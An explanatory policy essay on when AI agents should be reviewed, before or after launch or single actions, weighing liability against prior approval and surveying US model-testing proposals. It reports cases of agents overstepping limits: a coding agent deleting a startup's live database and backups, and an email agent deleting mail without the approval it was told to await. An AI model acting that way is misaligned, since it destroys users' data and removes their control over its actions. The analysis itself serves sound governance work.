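# Ex ante and ex post review of autonomous AI agents: when laws, standards and audits check them

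## AI agents and the moments at which they can be reviewed

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using outside tools, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort job applications, process invoices and maintain software. A chatbot produces text for someone to read, but an agent sends the message or moves the money itself, so its mistakes take effect before anyone has seen them. People who write rules for agents therefore have to decide when someone should check for mistakes. Lawyers and economists usually distinguish ex ante review, which takes place before something is allowed to happen, from ex post review, which takes place afterwards. A medicines regulator that approves a drug before sale works ex ante, and a court that awards damages after a crash works ex post. The two terms need more care with agents,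 because a check can come before or after any of several events.

### What makes a system an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, does not define the word "agent". It regulates "AI systems", which include agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues identify an agent by what it does: it breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools such as databases or payment services, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the result. The intergovernmental OECD gives a similar description in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, but reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for several agents working together.

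*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude developer Anthropic, describes this behaviour as a loop. Given photos of receipts from a business trip, an agent reads each one, sorts the expense and files it. If the company's system flags a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask to look up the expense policy before it tries again. The agent continues this way until it finishes the task or needs a person.

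People disagree about how much independence a system needs to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, requires that a system perform most tasks on its own, though it may still rely on a person for critical decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes in its usage statistics any AI system with tools that let it act, even one that waits for approval at every step. A low threshold covers tools that a clerk already supervises closely, while a high one lets a firm escape the category by adding an approval button. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that the people asked to approve a system's actions will end up rubber-stamping them.

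Three agents will serve as examples. A retailer's refund agent reads complaints, looks up orders and issues 10,000 refunds a day. An employer's recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews with the top candidates and sends rejections to the rest. A software company's operations agent writes code, tests it and installs it on the servers customers are using. Nannini and colleagues' taxonomy covers all three kinds of work, and most such agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools. Regulators distinguish them by the field they work in, the kind of action they take and whose rights that action affects.

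### The model, the product and the action

A rule can require review of the model, the product or a single action. The model is the trained system that a developer offers to many firms. The product is what a provider builds on that model. According to Anthropic, the provider adds a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, a set of tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems the agent can reach. A single action is one thing the agent does, such as issuing a refund, sending a rejection letter or changing a server.

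European law already separates model from product. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent running on another company's model creates two regulatory objects, with duties that may fall on two different companies. A case in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates why this separation is useful. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its own offices, and the business lost money. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO", did much better there. But when the same system was used at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The example covers only one business and a small sum, but a test of the model alone could not have predicted the different results, because both sites used the same model.

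The knowledge a reviewer needs is also spread across several firms. The developer knows the model's common failures but not what customers will do with it. The provider adapts the model to a particular use, often with less technical skill than the developer. The deployer, the business that puts the agent to work, understands that use best but may not know about the model's common failures. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single firm in the chain has complete information, though one firm may fill all three roles. Which firm a reviewer needs to ask therefore depends on what is being examined.

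### Before or after what

Suppose a developer releases a language model in January, and a retailer launches a refund agent built on it in March. In June the agent proposes to refund a customer $900. The retailer's payment software holds every refund above $500 until a clerk approves it. The clerk's check is ex ante for the payment, because the money has not yet left the account. It is also correct to call the check ex post if we think of regulation as the approval of products, because the agent launched three months earlier.

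| Check | Release of the model | Release of the refund agent | The payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests the model in December | before | before | before |
| The retailer tests the agent in February | after | before | before |
| The clerk approves the $900 refund in June | after | after | before |
| An auditor samples the June refunds in July | after | after | after |

Whether a review is ex ante or ex post therefore depends on the event it is measured against, such as the agent's launch, a change to the agent or a single payment. A bill that requires "prior review" of refund agents might mean one test in February, before the launch, or a clerk's decision before every payment, which would cost far more. If the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions in May, the February test no longer covers the instructions in use, and a new test could come before the change but after the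 launch.

The distinction between before and after also applies within daily use, long after an agent's launch. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides each run of an agent into a specification phase, in which a person sets the task and its limits; an action phase; and an inspection phase, in which the person studies what happened and revises the limits. The retailer's $500 threshold belongs to the specification phase, the clerk's approval to the action phase, and a reading of the logs to the inspection phase.

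### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

A rule can also govern one stage and be checked at another. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, call the stage that a rule governs its rule timing, and the stage at which someone assesses compliance its scrutiny timing. They consider a firm that trains an algorithm on past data and then applies it to new cases, such as a lender whose algorithm uses a borrower's financial history to decide whether to lend. They distinguish three stages, which are ex-ante (before training), ex-interim (after training but before deployment) and ex-post (after deployment). Nobody can check compliance with a rule before the conduct it governs has begun, so scrutiny comes at the same stage as the rule or later.

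Their terms can confuse readers who come from product regulation. They use "ex-ante" only for the time before training, and they call a safety test on a finished but unreleased model "ex-interim". In the more usual sense, that test is an ex ante review because it comes before release. The phrases "before training", "before release" and "after release" avoid this confusion.

A rule that forbids a developer from using ethnicity as an input when training the model behind the recruitment agent is a rule about design. An authority could demand proof of compliance as a condition of a licence to train, or in a filing before release. It could also wait until rejected applicants from a minority complain of unfair outcomes before examining what went into the training. Gillis and colleagues include this last arrangement in their scheme, as a limit on inputs with an analysis only after a claim of harm.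 The developer's duty is the same in each version, but in the last one people have already lost their chance at a job before anyone checks compliance.

American discrimination law works similarly. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, the disparity prompts an inquiry. The main question is then whether the employer had a business justification for the tool, for instance that it was meant to predict job performance, and answering it requires examining how the tool was developed. Late scrutiny is attractive largely because it costs less, since an authority investigates only where something seems to have gone wrong. A bill full of design duties may thus work as an ex post regime in practice, depending on who checks each duty and when.

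To cover agents, the scheme needs a separate stage for the moment before a single action. It treats everything after deployment as one stage, so the clerk's decision on the $900 refund and a lawsuit two years later both count as ex-post. This hardly matters for a lender's scoring formula, because an inspector who has the formula can work out before deployment what it will do with any applicant. But an agent's next step depends on what its tools have just returned, and nobody has the full list of those returns in advance.

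### Properties of agents that bear on timing

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, with an email to a customer as its example. A later review can lead to an apology or compensation, but it cannot unsend the email. The low figure, if anything, favours checks before the action, because few actions would need to be held. The estimate may not apply to other fields, though, because Claude classified the calls, judging each largely in isolation, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where earlier versions are often easy to restore.

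A supervisor may not have time to stop an agent that acts quickly. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, along with its backups. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion took a single call to the cloud provider, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Nobody watching a screen could have noticed the error, understood it and intervened within nine seconds. A block on the deletion, or an earlier review of what the agent had permission to delete, might have prevented the loss.

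The volume of refunds is another problem for the clerk. Approving 10,000 refunds at 30 seconds each would take over 83 hours, a full working day for more than ten people, leaving the retailer little reason to use the agent. Yet an error of $5 on every refund would cost $50,000 a day without any single payment looking wrong. Baum and colleagues write that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only once they have accumulated. Anthropic found in usage data that humans were involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It suggests that one reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply.

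Reed and colleagues use the term "recipients" for people who experience an agent's action without any part in producing it. The rental businesses that relied on PocketOS had chosen a software supplier, not the supplier's coding agent, and the incident record in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists them among those harmed. A buyer can test a product, negotiate the contract or decline to buy, but a recipient can usually object only after the action, and only if they learn that an agent was involved. Someone else has to make any earlier check on the recipient's behalf.

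Finally, an agent's behaviour varies with its tools, memory and instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real email account and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. The same set-up had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent began deleting emails from the real inbox without approval, apparently because it lost the instruction to wait while compressing the much larger volume of mail into its working memory. This is a single case, but Yue had tested the agent as a careful tester would, and weeks of good results on a small inbox were a poor guide to its behaviour on a large one.

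These properties matter to different degrees for the three example agents. The operations agent acts fast and can destroy things permanently, so review is most valuable before it acts. The refund agent is hard to review because it takes so many actions. The recruitment agent's rejection letters look much alike, and unfairness may show only across hundreds of applicants, so checking each letter before it goes out would probably catch very little.

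### The moments of review in order

A rule about training or design can meet its first real scrutiny at any of the moments below.

1. **Before the developer releases the model.** The developer, an outside tester or an authority examines the model's abilities and safeguards. Nobody yet knows that a retailer will use it for refunds.
2. **Before the provider releases the agent, and again when it changes.** Someone certifies or registers the product, as the AI Act requires for some uses, and decides whether a later change calls for a fresh assessment.
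3. **At an audit.** An auditor compares the agent, or the firm's way of managing it, with a published standard. This can happen before launch or at intervals afterwards.
4. **Before a single action takes effect.** Software or a person allows, blocks or holds the $900 refund.
5. **During use.** The provider collects data on how the agent behaves, an authority may inspect it, and either may suspend or withdraw it.
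6. **After harm.** A court or an authority decides whether a firm broke a duty and who pays.

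## Choosing between prior review and liability

A legislator who worries about AI agents wrongly refusing refunds or deleting databases can make firms pass a check before they launch an agent, or let them launch freely and make them pay for any harm it causes. Economists call the second method liability, and they judge it mainly by how it affects what firms do before an accident. A firm that expects to pay for a deleted database has a reason to restrict what its agent can delete.

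Liability is already the main legal check on the most advanced AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes ex ante regulation of foundation models, the general-purpose models that agents run on, as "anemic". Until that changes, he expects tort law, the general law of compensation for injuries, to govern them. The practical question is therefore usually whether to add prior review to existing liability.

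### Four determinants

The standard approach to choosing between prior review and liability comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine which method works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the victims will sue, and what each method costs to run.

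Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works well when the firm understands its own risks better than an authority could. In Shavell's example, a man chops down a tree in his backyard, and no authority could know the chance of it hitting the neighbour's garage. This knowledge advantage disappears when everyone knows the danger, as with fast driving near a school, or when only specialists can assess it, as with many health risks. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A firm that cannot interpret its own agent may know little more about the risks than an authority does.

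Liability deters a firm less when the firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof." As Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a small firm's product could cause many deaths. Liability also deters less when victims are unlikely to sue. Some cannot trace the harm to its source, some discover it years later, and some lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

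Liability costs less to run than prior review, because courts act only when someone has suffered harm, while inspectors must be paid whether or not harm occurs. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that the tort system is more effective for very unlikely events. But some very unlikely events also cause the most harm, more than firms can pay for. For these rare catastrophes, the lower running costs of liability must be weighed against firms' inability to pay, which favours prior review.

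### A worked example

Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million harm from 1% to 0.2%. It prevents an expected loss of 0.8% of $50 million, or $400,000, so it is worth its cost to society. But a firm with $10 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued if the harm occurs would expect to save only 0.8% × 50% × $10 million, or $40,000, so it would not take the precaution.

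A rule that requires the precaution before launch corrects this. But the authority may be unable to distinguish this firm from one whose worst possible harm is $5 million, in which case it must impose the same rule on both. The table adds a wealthy firm for comparison. All three firms face a 50% chance of being sued.

| Firm | Worst harm | Assets | Worth of the precaution to society | Saving to the firm under liability |
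|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly funded | $50 million | $10 million | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Low-risk | $5 million | $10 million | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Wealthy | $50 million | $60 million | $400,000 | $200,000 |

Liability works for the wealthy firm, which buys the precaution, and for the low-risk firm, which sensibly does not. It fails for the thinly funded firm, which skips the precaution. The prior rule makes that firm buy it, but also makes the low-risk firm spend $100,000 to prevent $40,000 of expected harm, wasting $60,000. Since society loses a net $300,000 whenever a thinly funded firm skips the precaution, the rule is better than liability unless low-risk firms outnumber thinly funded ones by more than five to one.

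Making lawsuits easier would not be enough here. Even if victims were certain to sue, the thinly funded firm would save only $80,000 by taking the precaution. Switching to a negligence rule, under which a firm that took proper care owes nothing, would not help much either. The precaution would then eliminate the firm's entire expected payment, but that is only 1% × 50% × $10 million, or $50,000.

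### Why both together usually work better

Applying a strict rule to every firm causes waste at the low-risk firm. If firms are also liable for harm, the authority can set a milder rule. Suppose a lighter version of the precaution costs $10,000 and cuts the chance of harm from 1% to 0.6%. It is worth $20,000 at the low-risk firm, so requiring it there wastes nothing. The wealthy firm still chooses the full precaution, because moving up to it costs another $90,000 and saves $100,000 in expected payments. Only the thinly funded firm stops at the lighter version when it should do more. If there are two low-risk firms for each firm of the other types, the light rule combined with liability does better than the strict rule and better than liability alone.

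Shavell proves the general result in a second paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each party in the model chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of causing a harm *h*. The socially optimal level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A party with assets *y* that faces a probability *q* of suit instead minimises *x + p(x)q* min(*h*, *y*), and so spends too little. The authority knows how *h* varies across the population but cannot observe each party's *h*. Its best single standard is the level of care that suits the average party, which is too strict for safe parties and too lax for dangerous ones.

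Adding liability lets the authority lower that standard, because dangerous parties will exceed it anyway. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harms are spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If parties also face liability, with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70 and binds only those who could cause less than about $13,000 of harm.

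The result does not always hold. If assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of being sued falls to 50%, the best standard goes back up to $86.12, nobody exceeds it, and liability adds nothing. If every party can pay in full and is certain to be sued, liability alone is best. The model also assumes that all parties have the same assets and the same chance of being sued, and that everyone obeys the standard. It leaves out administrative costs, which matter in practice because a country that uses both methods pays for inspectors as well as courts.

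In an extension of the model, the authority knows something about the risk that the parties do not. For example, it could collect incident reports from hundreds of deployers, each of which sees only its own agent. The case for a prior rule is then stronger when firms underestimate the danger. If they overestimate it enough, liability already makes them more careful than they need to be, and a rule adds nothing useful.

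### The determinants applied to three agents

For each of the three example agents, the four determinants do not all favour the same method. The table shows which method each determinant favours.

| | Refund agent | Recruitment agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk best | The retailer: liability | Perhaps an authority with data from many employers: prior review | The software company: liability |
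| Can the firm pay | Usually: liability | Usually: liability | Often not: prior review |
| Will victims sue | Rarely: prior review | Rarely: prior review | Usually: liability |
| What prior review costs | Little, for one test before launch: prior review | Little, for one test of the ranking: prior review | A lot, because the code keeps changing: liability |

A retailer whose agent refunds too much loses its own money, so it needs no law to make it avoid that. But if the agent wrongly denies 200 customers a day a $20 refund, those customers together lose $4,000 a day, or nearly $1.5 million a year, and hardly anyone sues over $20. The retailer knows its business and can afford to pay damages, so liability lacks only someone to bring the claims. An authority could take on that role after launch by sampling refusals and fining the retailer for wrongful ones, without approving the agent beforehand.

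Fines do not help when a firm cannot pay damages, because both come from the same assets. The software company understands its servers better than any inspector, and its customers notice an outage and know whom to blame. But one bad deletion by the operations agent could cost those customers more than the company is worth. The same agent at a large bank would not raise this problem. A rule based only on the type of agent would therefore miss the most important factor here, the size of the possible harm relative to the firm's assets.

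The recruitment agent is the hardest case to settle. Applicants rarely know why they were rejected, and the employer may not know either. A fine gives the employer a reason to find out, but it comes too late for those applicants. Prior review seems more worthwhile here than for the other two agents, because a single test before launch can examine the ranking that every applicant will face.

### Learning after approval

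Shavell's comparison covers a single moment, with the risk already fixed. In practice, firms and authorities learn about a product while people use it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this learning in two phases.

In the first phase, the firm pays for tests before launch, and the results gradually raise or lower everyone's estimate of the probability that the product is good for society. The firm gives up if the estimate falls far enough, and the product goes on sale if it rises far enough. In the second phase, ordinary use keeps providing evidence at no cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. If the estimate drops below a third level, the product leaves the market permanently. For example, an ideal authority might abandon testing at 20%, launch at 70% and withdraw at 40%. Left alone, the firm would launch at once and never withdraw,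 because in the model it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

The best legal response depends on how much of the product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. A vaccine maker, for instance, cannot charge people who avoid infection because others took the vaccine. If there is no such outside benefit, making the firm pay for the full harm produces the ideal outcome without an approval process. If others do benefit, full liability makes the firm abandon tests and withdraw the product too early, because it pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. The authority should then charge the firm less than the full harm. Above a certain level of outside benefit, Henry and colleagues would remove liability altogether and make both approval and withdrawal more lenient than the ideal levels. This leniency encourages testing, since the firm pays for the tests and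 will not start them if approval is too hard to get.

The case for lenient approval therefore applies only to products with large outside benefits. When those benefits are smaller, approval and withdrawal stay at their ideal levels, and liability discourages firms from persisting too long with bad products. Most of the savings from a refund agent probably go to the retailer, so the model gives little reason to shield the retailer from liability.

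Henry and colleagues find similar patterns in existing regulation. Aircraft approval relies heavily on the manufacturers. A US government audit found that one manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX went from first flight to certification in 394 days. However, regulators' use of this approach does not show that it is right, and two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed. Drugs fit the model less well. Their large outside benefits should mean lenient approval, yet they take an average of twelve years to get from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States. Henry and colleagues find the leniency after approval instead, when the authority has difficulty ordering a timely withdrawal.

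The model assumes that test results are public, that the authority can commit to its standards in advance and that withdrawal costs nothing. It also assumes that a bad product causes harm at a steady rate for as long as it is on sale. That fits a refund agent that makes small errors every day, but an operations agent is more likely to do its damage all at once. In a version of the model with sudden accidents, liability no longer leads the firm to withdraw the product after an accident, so the authority has to order the withdrawal, by which time the data are already lost.

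### When undoing is costly

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, drop the assumption that withdrawal is free. An authority can block an activity at the start, or allow it, learn its true effect after one period and then decide whether to undo it at a cost. Nobody learns the effect if the activity never begins. If the firm is willing to go ahead, the authority should block the activity at the start only if it does more harm than good on average and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount.

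For example, suppose a new agent is equally likely to bring society $10 million a year or to cost it $14 million a year, and that only two years matter. On average it loses $2 million a year, but allowing it for a year and then stopping it only if it proves harmful can still be better than blocking it. The expected result is a loss of $2 million in the first year and a gain of $5 million in the second, minus half the cost of stopping it. If stopping costs $1 million, society comes out $2.5 million ahead on average. If stopping costs more than $6 million, the authority should block the agent at the start.

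Greater uncertainty can therefore be a reason to allow an activity rather than forbid it, provided that the activity is easy to stop. But "undoing" in the model only means ending the activity from then on, and the first year's harm still counts. An operations agent may be easy to switch off, but that does not recover a database it has deleted. If most of the possible harm would occur before the first chance to stop, that chance is worth much less.

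The threat of later review also changes how firms behave. Some may not start a useful activity if they fear having to undo it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that an authority can then do better by promising not to review the activity again, or by applying a more forgiving standard later. Other firms may behave better to avoid a reversal. Firms can also make an activity expensive to undo, which favours deciding earlier. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point to Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval and later began integrating the two platforms, making a break-up more expensive. An employer could unintentionally do something similar by dismissing its recruiters once the recruitment agent is running.

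Three of the assumptions favour the authority or narrow the result: the true effect becomes public after one period in the basic model, the authority cares only about social welfare, and the firm faces approval but no liability. The first assumption is doubtful for the recruitment agent, whose effect on minority applicants might stay hidden for years unless someone collects the data.

### Rules on the trained system before deployment

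The models so far assume that an authority can judge a product only by its results. Gillis and colleagues argue that someone can also examine an algorithm after the firm has trained it but before it affects anyone. Rules that apply before training are rigid because nobody knows yet what the data will contain, and penalties for bad outcomes also punish firms for bad luck. A rule on the trained system can address what the firm chose to do.

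They illustrate the argument with a lender that can adopt a risky or a conservative lending policy. The authority values the risky policy at 5 if the economy does well and −1 if it does badly, and the conservative policy at 2 either way. The lender always prefers the risky policy, even in the quarter of cases where its training data make a bad economy certain. Without regulation, the authority's average result is 2. If it audits the trained policy before deployment and requires the conservative one in those cases, the average rises to 2.75. The audit is therefore worth doing only if it costs less than 0.75.

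Auditing after the outcome enforces the same rule at lower cost. If the authority audits only when risky loans have met a bad economy, which happens a quarter of the time, the expected audit cost falls to a quarter, and the lender behaves just as well because it fears the penalty. If the authority instead punishes every bad outcome without an audit, the lender chooses the safe policy even when its data favour the risky one. The authority's result falls back to 2, and the lender's average profit drops from 4 to 2.5. High audit costs are thus an argument against checking every firm before deployment, but not necessarily against the rule itself. Auditing later works only if the firm fears the penalty, and a firm with few assets may not, which is a reason to check such a firm before deployment.

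The argument is harder to apply to a general agent, which has no fixed formula to inspect. Gillis and colleagues contrast algorithms with human decision-makers, whose policies nobody can fully describe in advance. An operations agent that speeds up a checkout page one day and moves customer records the next is closer to a human employee in this respect.

A simplified description of a complex system can still be enough for an authority if it preserves the difference that matters. In the lending example, the authority only needs to tell the risky policy from the others. With the recruitment agent, it could run the same test CVs through every employer's ranking and compare the results, so the argument applies almost unchanged. With the operations agent, nobody knows in advance which difference will matter. Whatever tasks come later, an inspector can check the agent's permissions, for instance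 whether it can delete a live database and its backups. Gillis and colleagues allow for simple restrictions of this kind, which are easier to verify. But such a check does not catch harm done within the permissions, as when an agent that is allowed to install code installs bad code.

### The case against prior review

The most common complaint is that regulators do not know enough. Shavell argues that direct regulation may be inefficient because regulators have limited knowledge of risks and of what it costs to reduce them. In Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus's *Regulation and responsible innovation*, the authority cannot investigate a product until it is on the market. One reply is that courts often need the same knowledge. To decide whether a firm was negligent, a judge has to work out how much care it should have taken. Only strict liability avoids this question, because the firm pays whether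 or not it was careful.

An authority can also set limits without knowing how dangerous a technology is. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy that does best in the worst case, when the authority cannot predict what a firm will learn or how fast. They propose a regulatory sandbox, in which the firm experiments freely up to a fixed limit and then must stop. Without the limit, a firm that sees no disaster could grow steadily more confident and keep expanding, even though the authority would have stopped on the same evidence. For the refund agent, the limit might start at 500 refunds a day. The authority should raise it only when its own view of the agent's safety changes, so it still needs some expertise to avoid keeping the limit too low for too long. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a related design,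 in which the authority first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox test, then uses what it has learned to release or withdraw the system.

The second objection to prior review is delay. Medical devices take three to seven years from pre-clinical testing to US approval, and an agent that waited that long would run on an obsolete model. Authorities may also be too cautious even when they are quick. Figueroa and colleagues expect this of any regulator that puts consumers ahead of firms' profits. They cite the bans on genetically modified crops and the sweetener cyclamate as precautions that blocked something valuable, but they also credit precautionary bans on the drug thalidomide and on ozone-depleting chemicals with averting severe harm. Four cases are too few to show whether regulators more often block something valuable or allow something harmful. A better answer is to review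 less. Checking whether an agent can delete backups need not take years, and by Ottaviani and Wickelgren's reasoning, an authority need not block a system that is easy to stop and does little damage before then.

Prior review may also protect established firms. A review that costs $200,000 adds $20 per customer for a provider with 10,000 customers and $2,000 for one with 100. Large firms can also lobby for such rules, and Shavell accepts that interest groups shape the regulation that countries actually adopt. Liability, however, favors thinly funded firms. In the worked example, the thinly funded firm skips a $100,000 precaution that its wealthy rival buys, and its costs are lower partly because it will never pay for some of the harm it does to others. An authority can help newcomers by making the review cheap or by exempting uses that could do little damage. Exempting firms just for being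 small would remove the check on those least able to pay for harm.

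## Reviewing models before release

By testing a language model once before release, a developer can learn something about every refund, recruitment or operations agent that customers will build on it. Several American proposals rely on this kind of review. Drafters of such proposals must decide which models to cover, which event triggers the duty to test, who runs the tests, what counts as passing, how long the review may take and what happens if a model fails.

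### Four American instruments

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could ask for a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that training produces). A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill makes only participation a condition of release, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly on every test. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish testing.

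The programme may lack a pass mark because its purpose is to collect evidence for a later rule. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, based on the test results. That evidence could be hard to use because the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system behaving contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this would cover a chatbot that answers in French when told to use English.

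Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action on the bill since its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. Senator Blackburn's office has drafted a broader AI bill, and the section headings in one of its titles match the Hawley-Blumenthal scheme. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

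Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require the most advanced models to go through a "secure testing environment" before deployment, according to his office's announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (July 2026). The Act would also create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, modelled on the one in aviation. The announcement gives no threshold, deadline or penalty. It also gives no pass mark, and the testing requirement would be much weaker if developers only had to submit a model and it didn't have to pass.

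President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is voluntary and concerns only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the models to "other trusted partners", who get them early to help protect critical infrastructure. Public release may come later. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

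The order states that nothing in its section on models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Developers who take part still decide when to release their models publicly, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

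The government has had more influence in practice than the order suggests. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, it offered them only to a small group of partners, at the administration's request. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reviewed them. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026). All this happened before the framework existed. A developer that values the government's goodwill may treat a voluntary review much like a licence, but without a published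 standard to meet or a formal refusal to appeal against.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would also owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no text by mid-September.

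| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Warner bill, as announced | Executive order | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | "Most advanced" models | Above a classified level of cyber ability | Those with the most advanced capabilities |
| Event that starts the duty | Development for taking part; release for the ban | Deployment | None, since taking part is voluntary | Release, for the power to block |
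| Who tests | Energy Department | Not stated | Federal agencies | Disputed |
| Pass mark | None | Not stated | None published | "Unsafe", not yet defined |
| Deadline | None for the tests | Not stated | Up to 30 days of access | Not reported |
| After a bad result | A report to the developer | Not stated | Nothing binding | Government may block release |
| Status | In committee | Announced July 2026 | Signed; framework secret in September | Under negotiation in September |

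The pass mark is probably the hardest item to write. An authority can measure whether a model is able to break into a simulated company network, but it then has to decide how much of that ability is too much. Defenders use the same ability to find flaws in their own systems, and the executive order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to suitable covered models. A high benchmark score is therefore a reason to keep a model from some customers and to give it to others sooner, which a single yes-or-no decision at release cannot do. Staged release, as with GPT-5.6, allows both but requires someone to choose the customers.

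### The comparison with drug approval

People who want a licence for AI models often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company must run trials, usually in small groups first and larger ones later, before the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell call this "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), meaning a licence that depends on a required minimum of experiments. By that definition, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires the experiments but not the licence. The Senate draft includes the power to refuse approval, but its negotiators have not agreed on the experiments.

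Carpenter and Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval would suit the most advanced AI if legislators simply copied it. They argue that the product is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms, that the risks may spread from one place to another, and that several actors share the work of building and using a model. The difficulty of defining the product and the number of actors involved are especially serious problems for agents. The FDA approves a particular substance for a particular use, and that substance stays the same, whereas a model has no fixed use and the agents built on it keep changing. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, though, and expect better tests and experience with lighter rules to make it more workable.

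Cole Salvador is more favourable in *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring approval for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission before large-scale training and again before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Salvador still lists five difficulties: developers might deploy without permission, someone has to specify what makes a model ready, the tests have to be reliable, safe models need an early way out of the process, and the scheme must not cost too much. The American instruments have so far avoided the second difficulty.

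Medicine also provides evidence on how much a well-funded approval system misses. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years after approval. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new "boxed" warnings (the most serious kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. They found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). Half of the affected drugs had their first event more than 4.2 years after approval.

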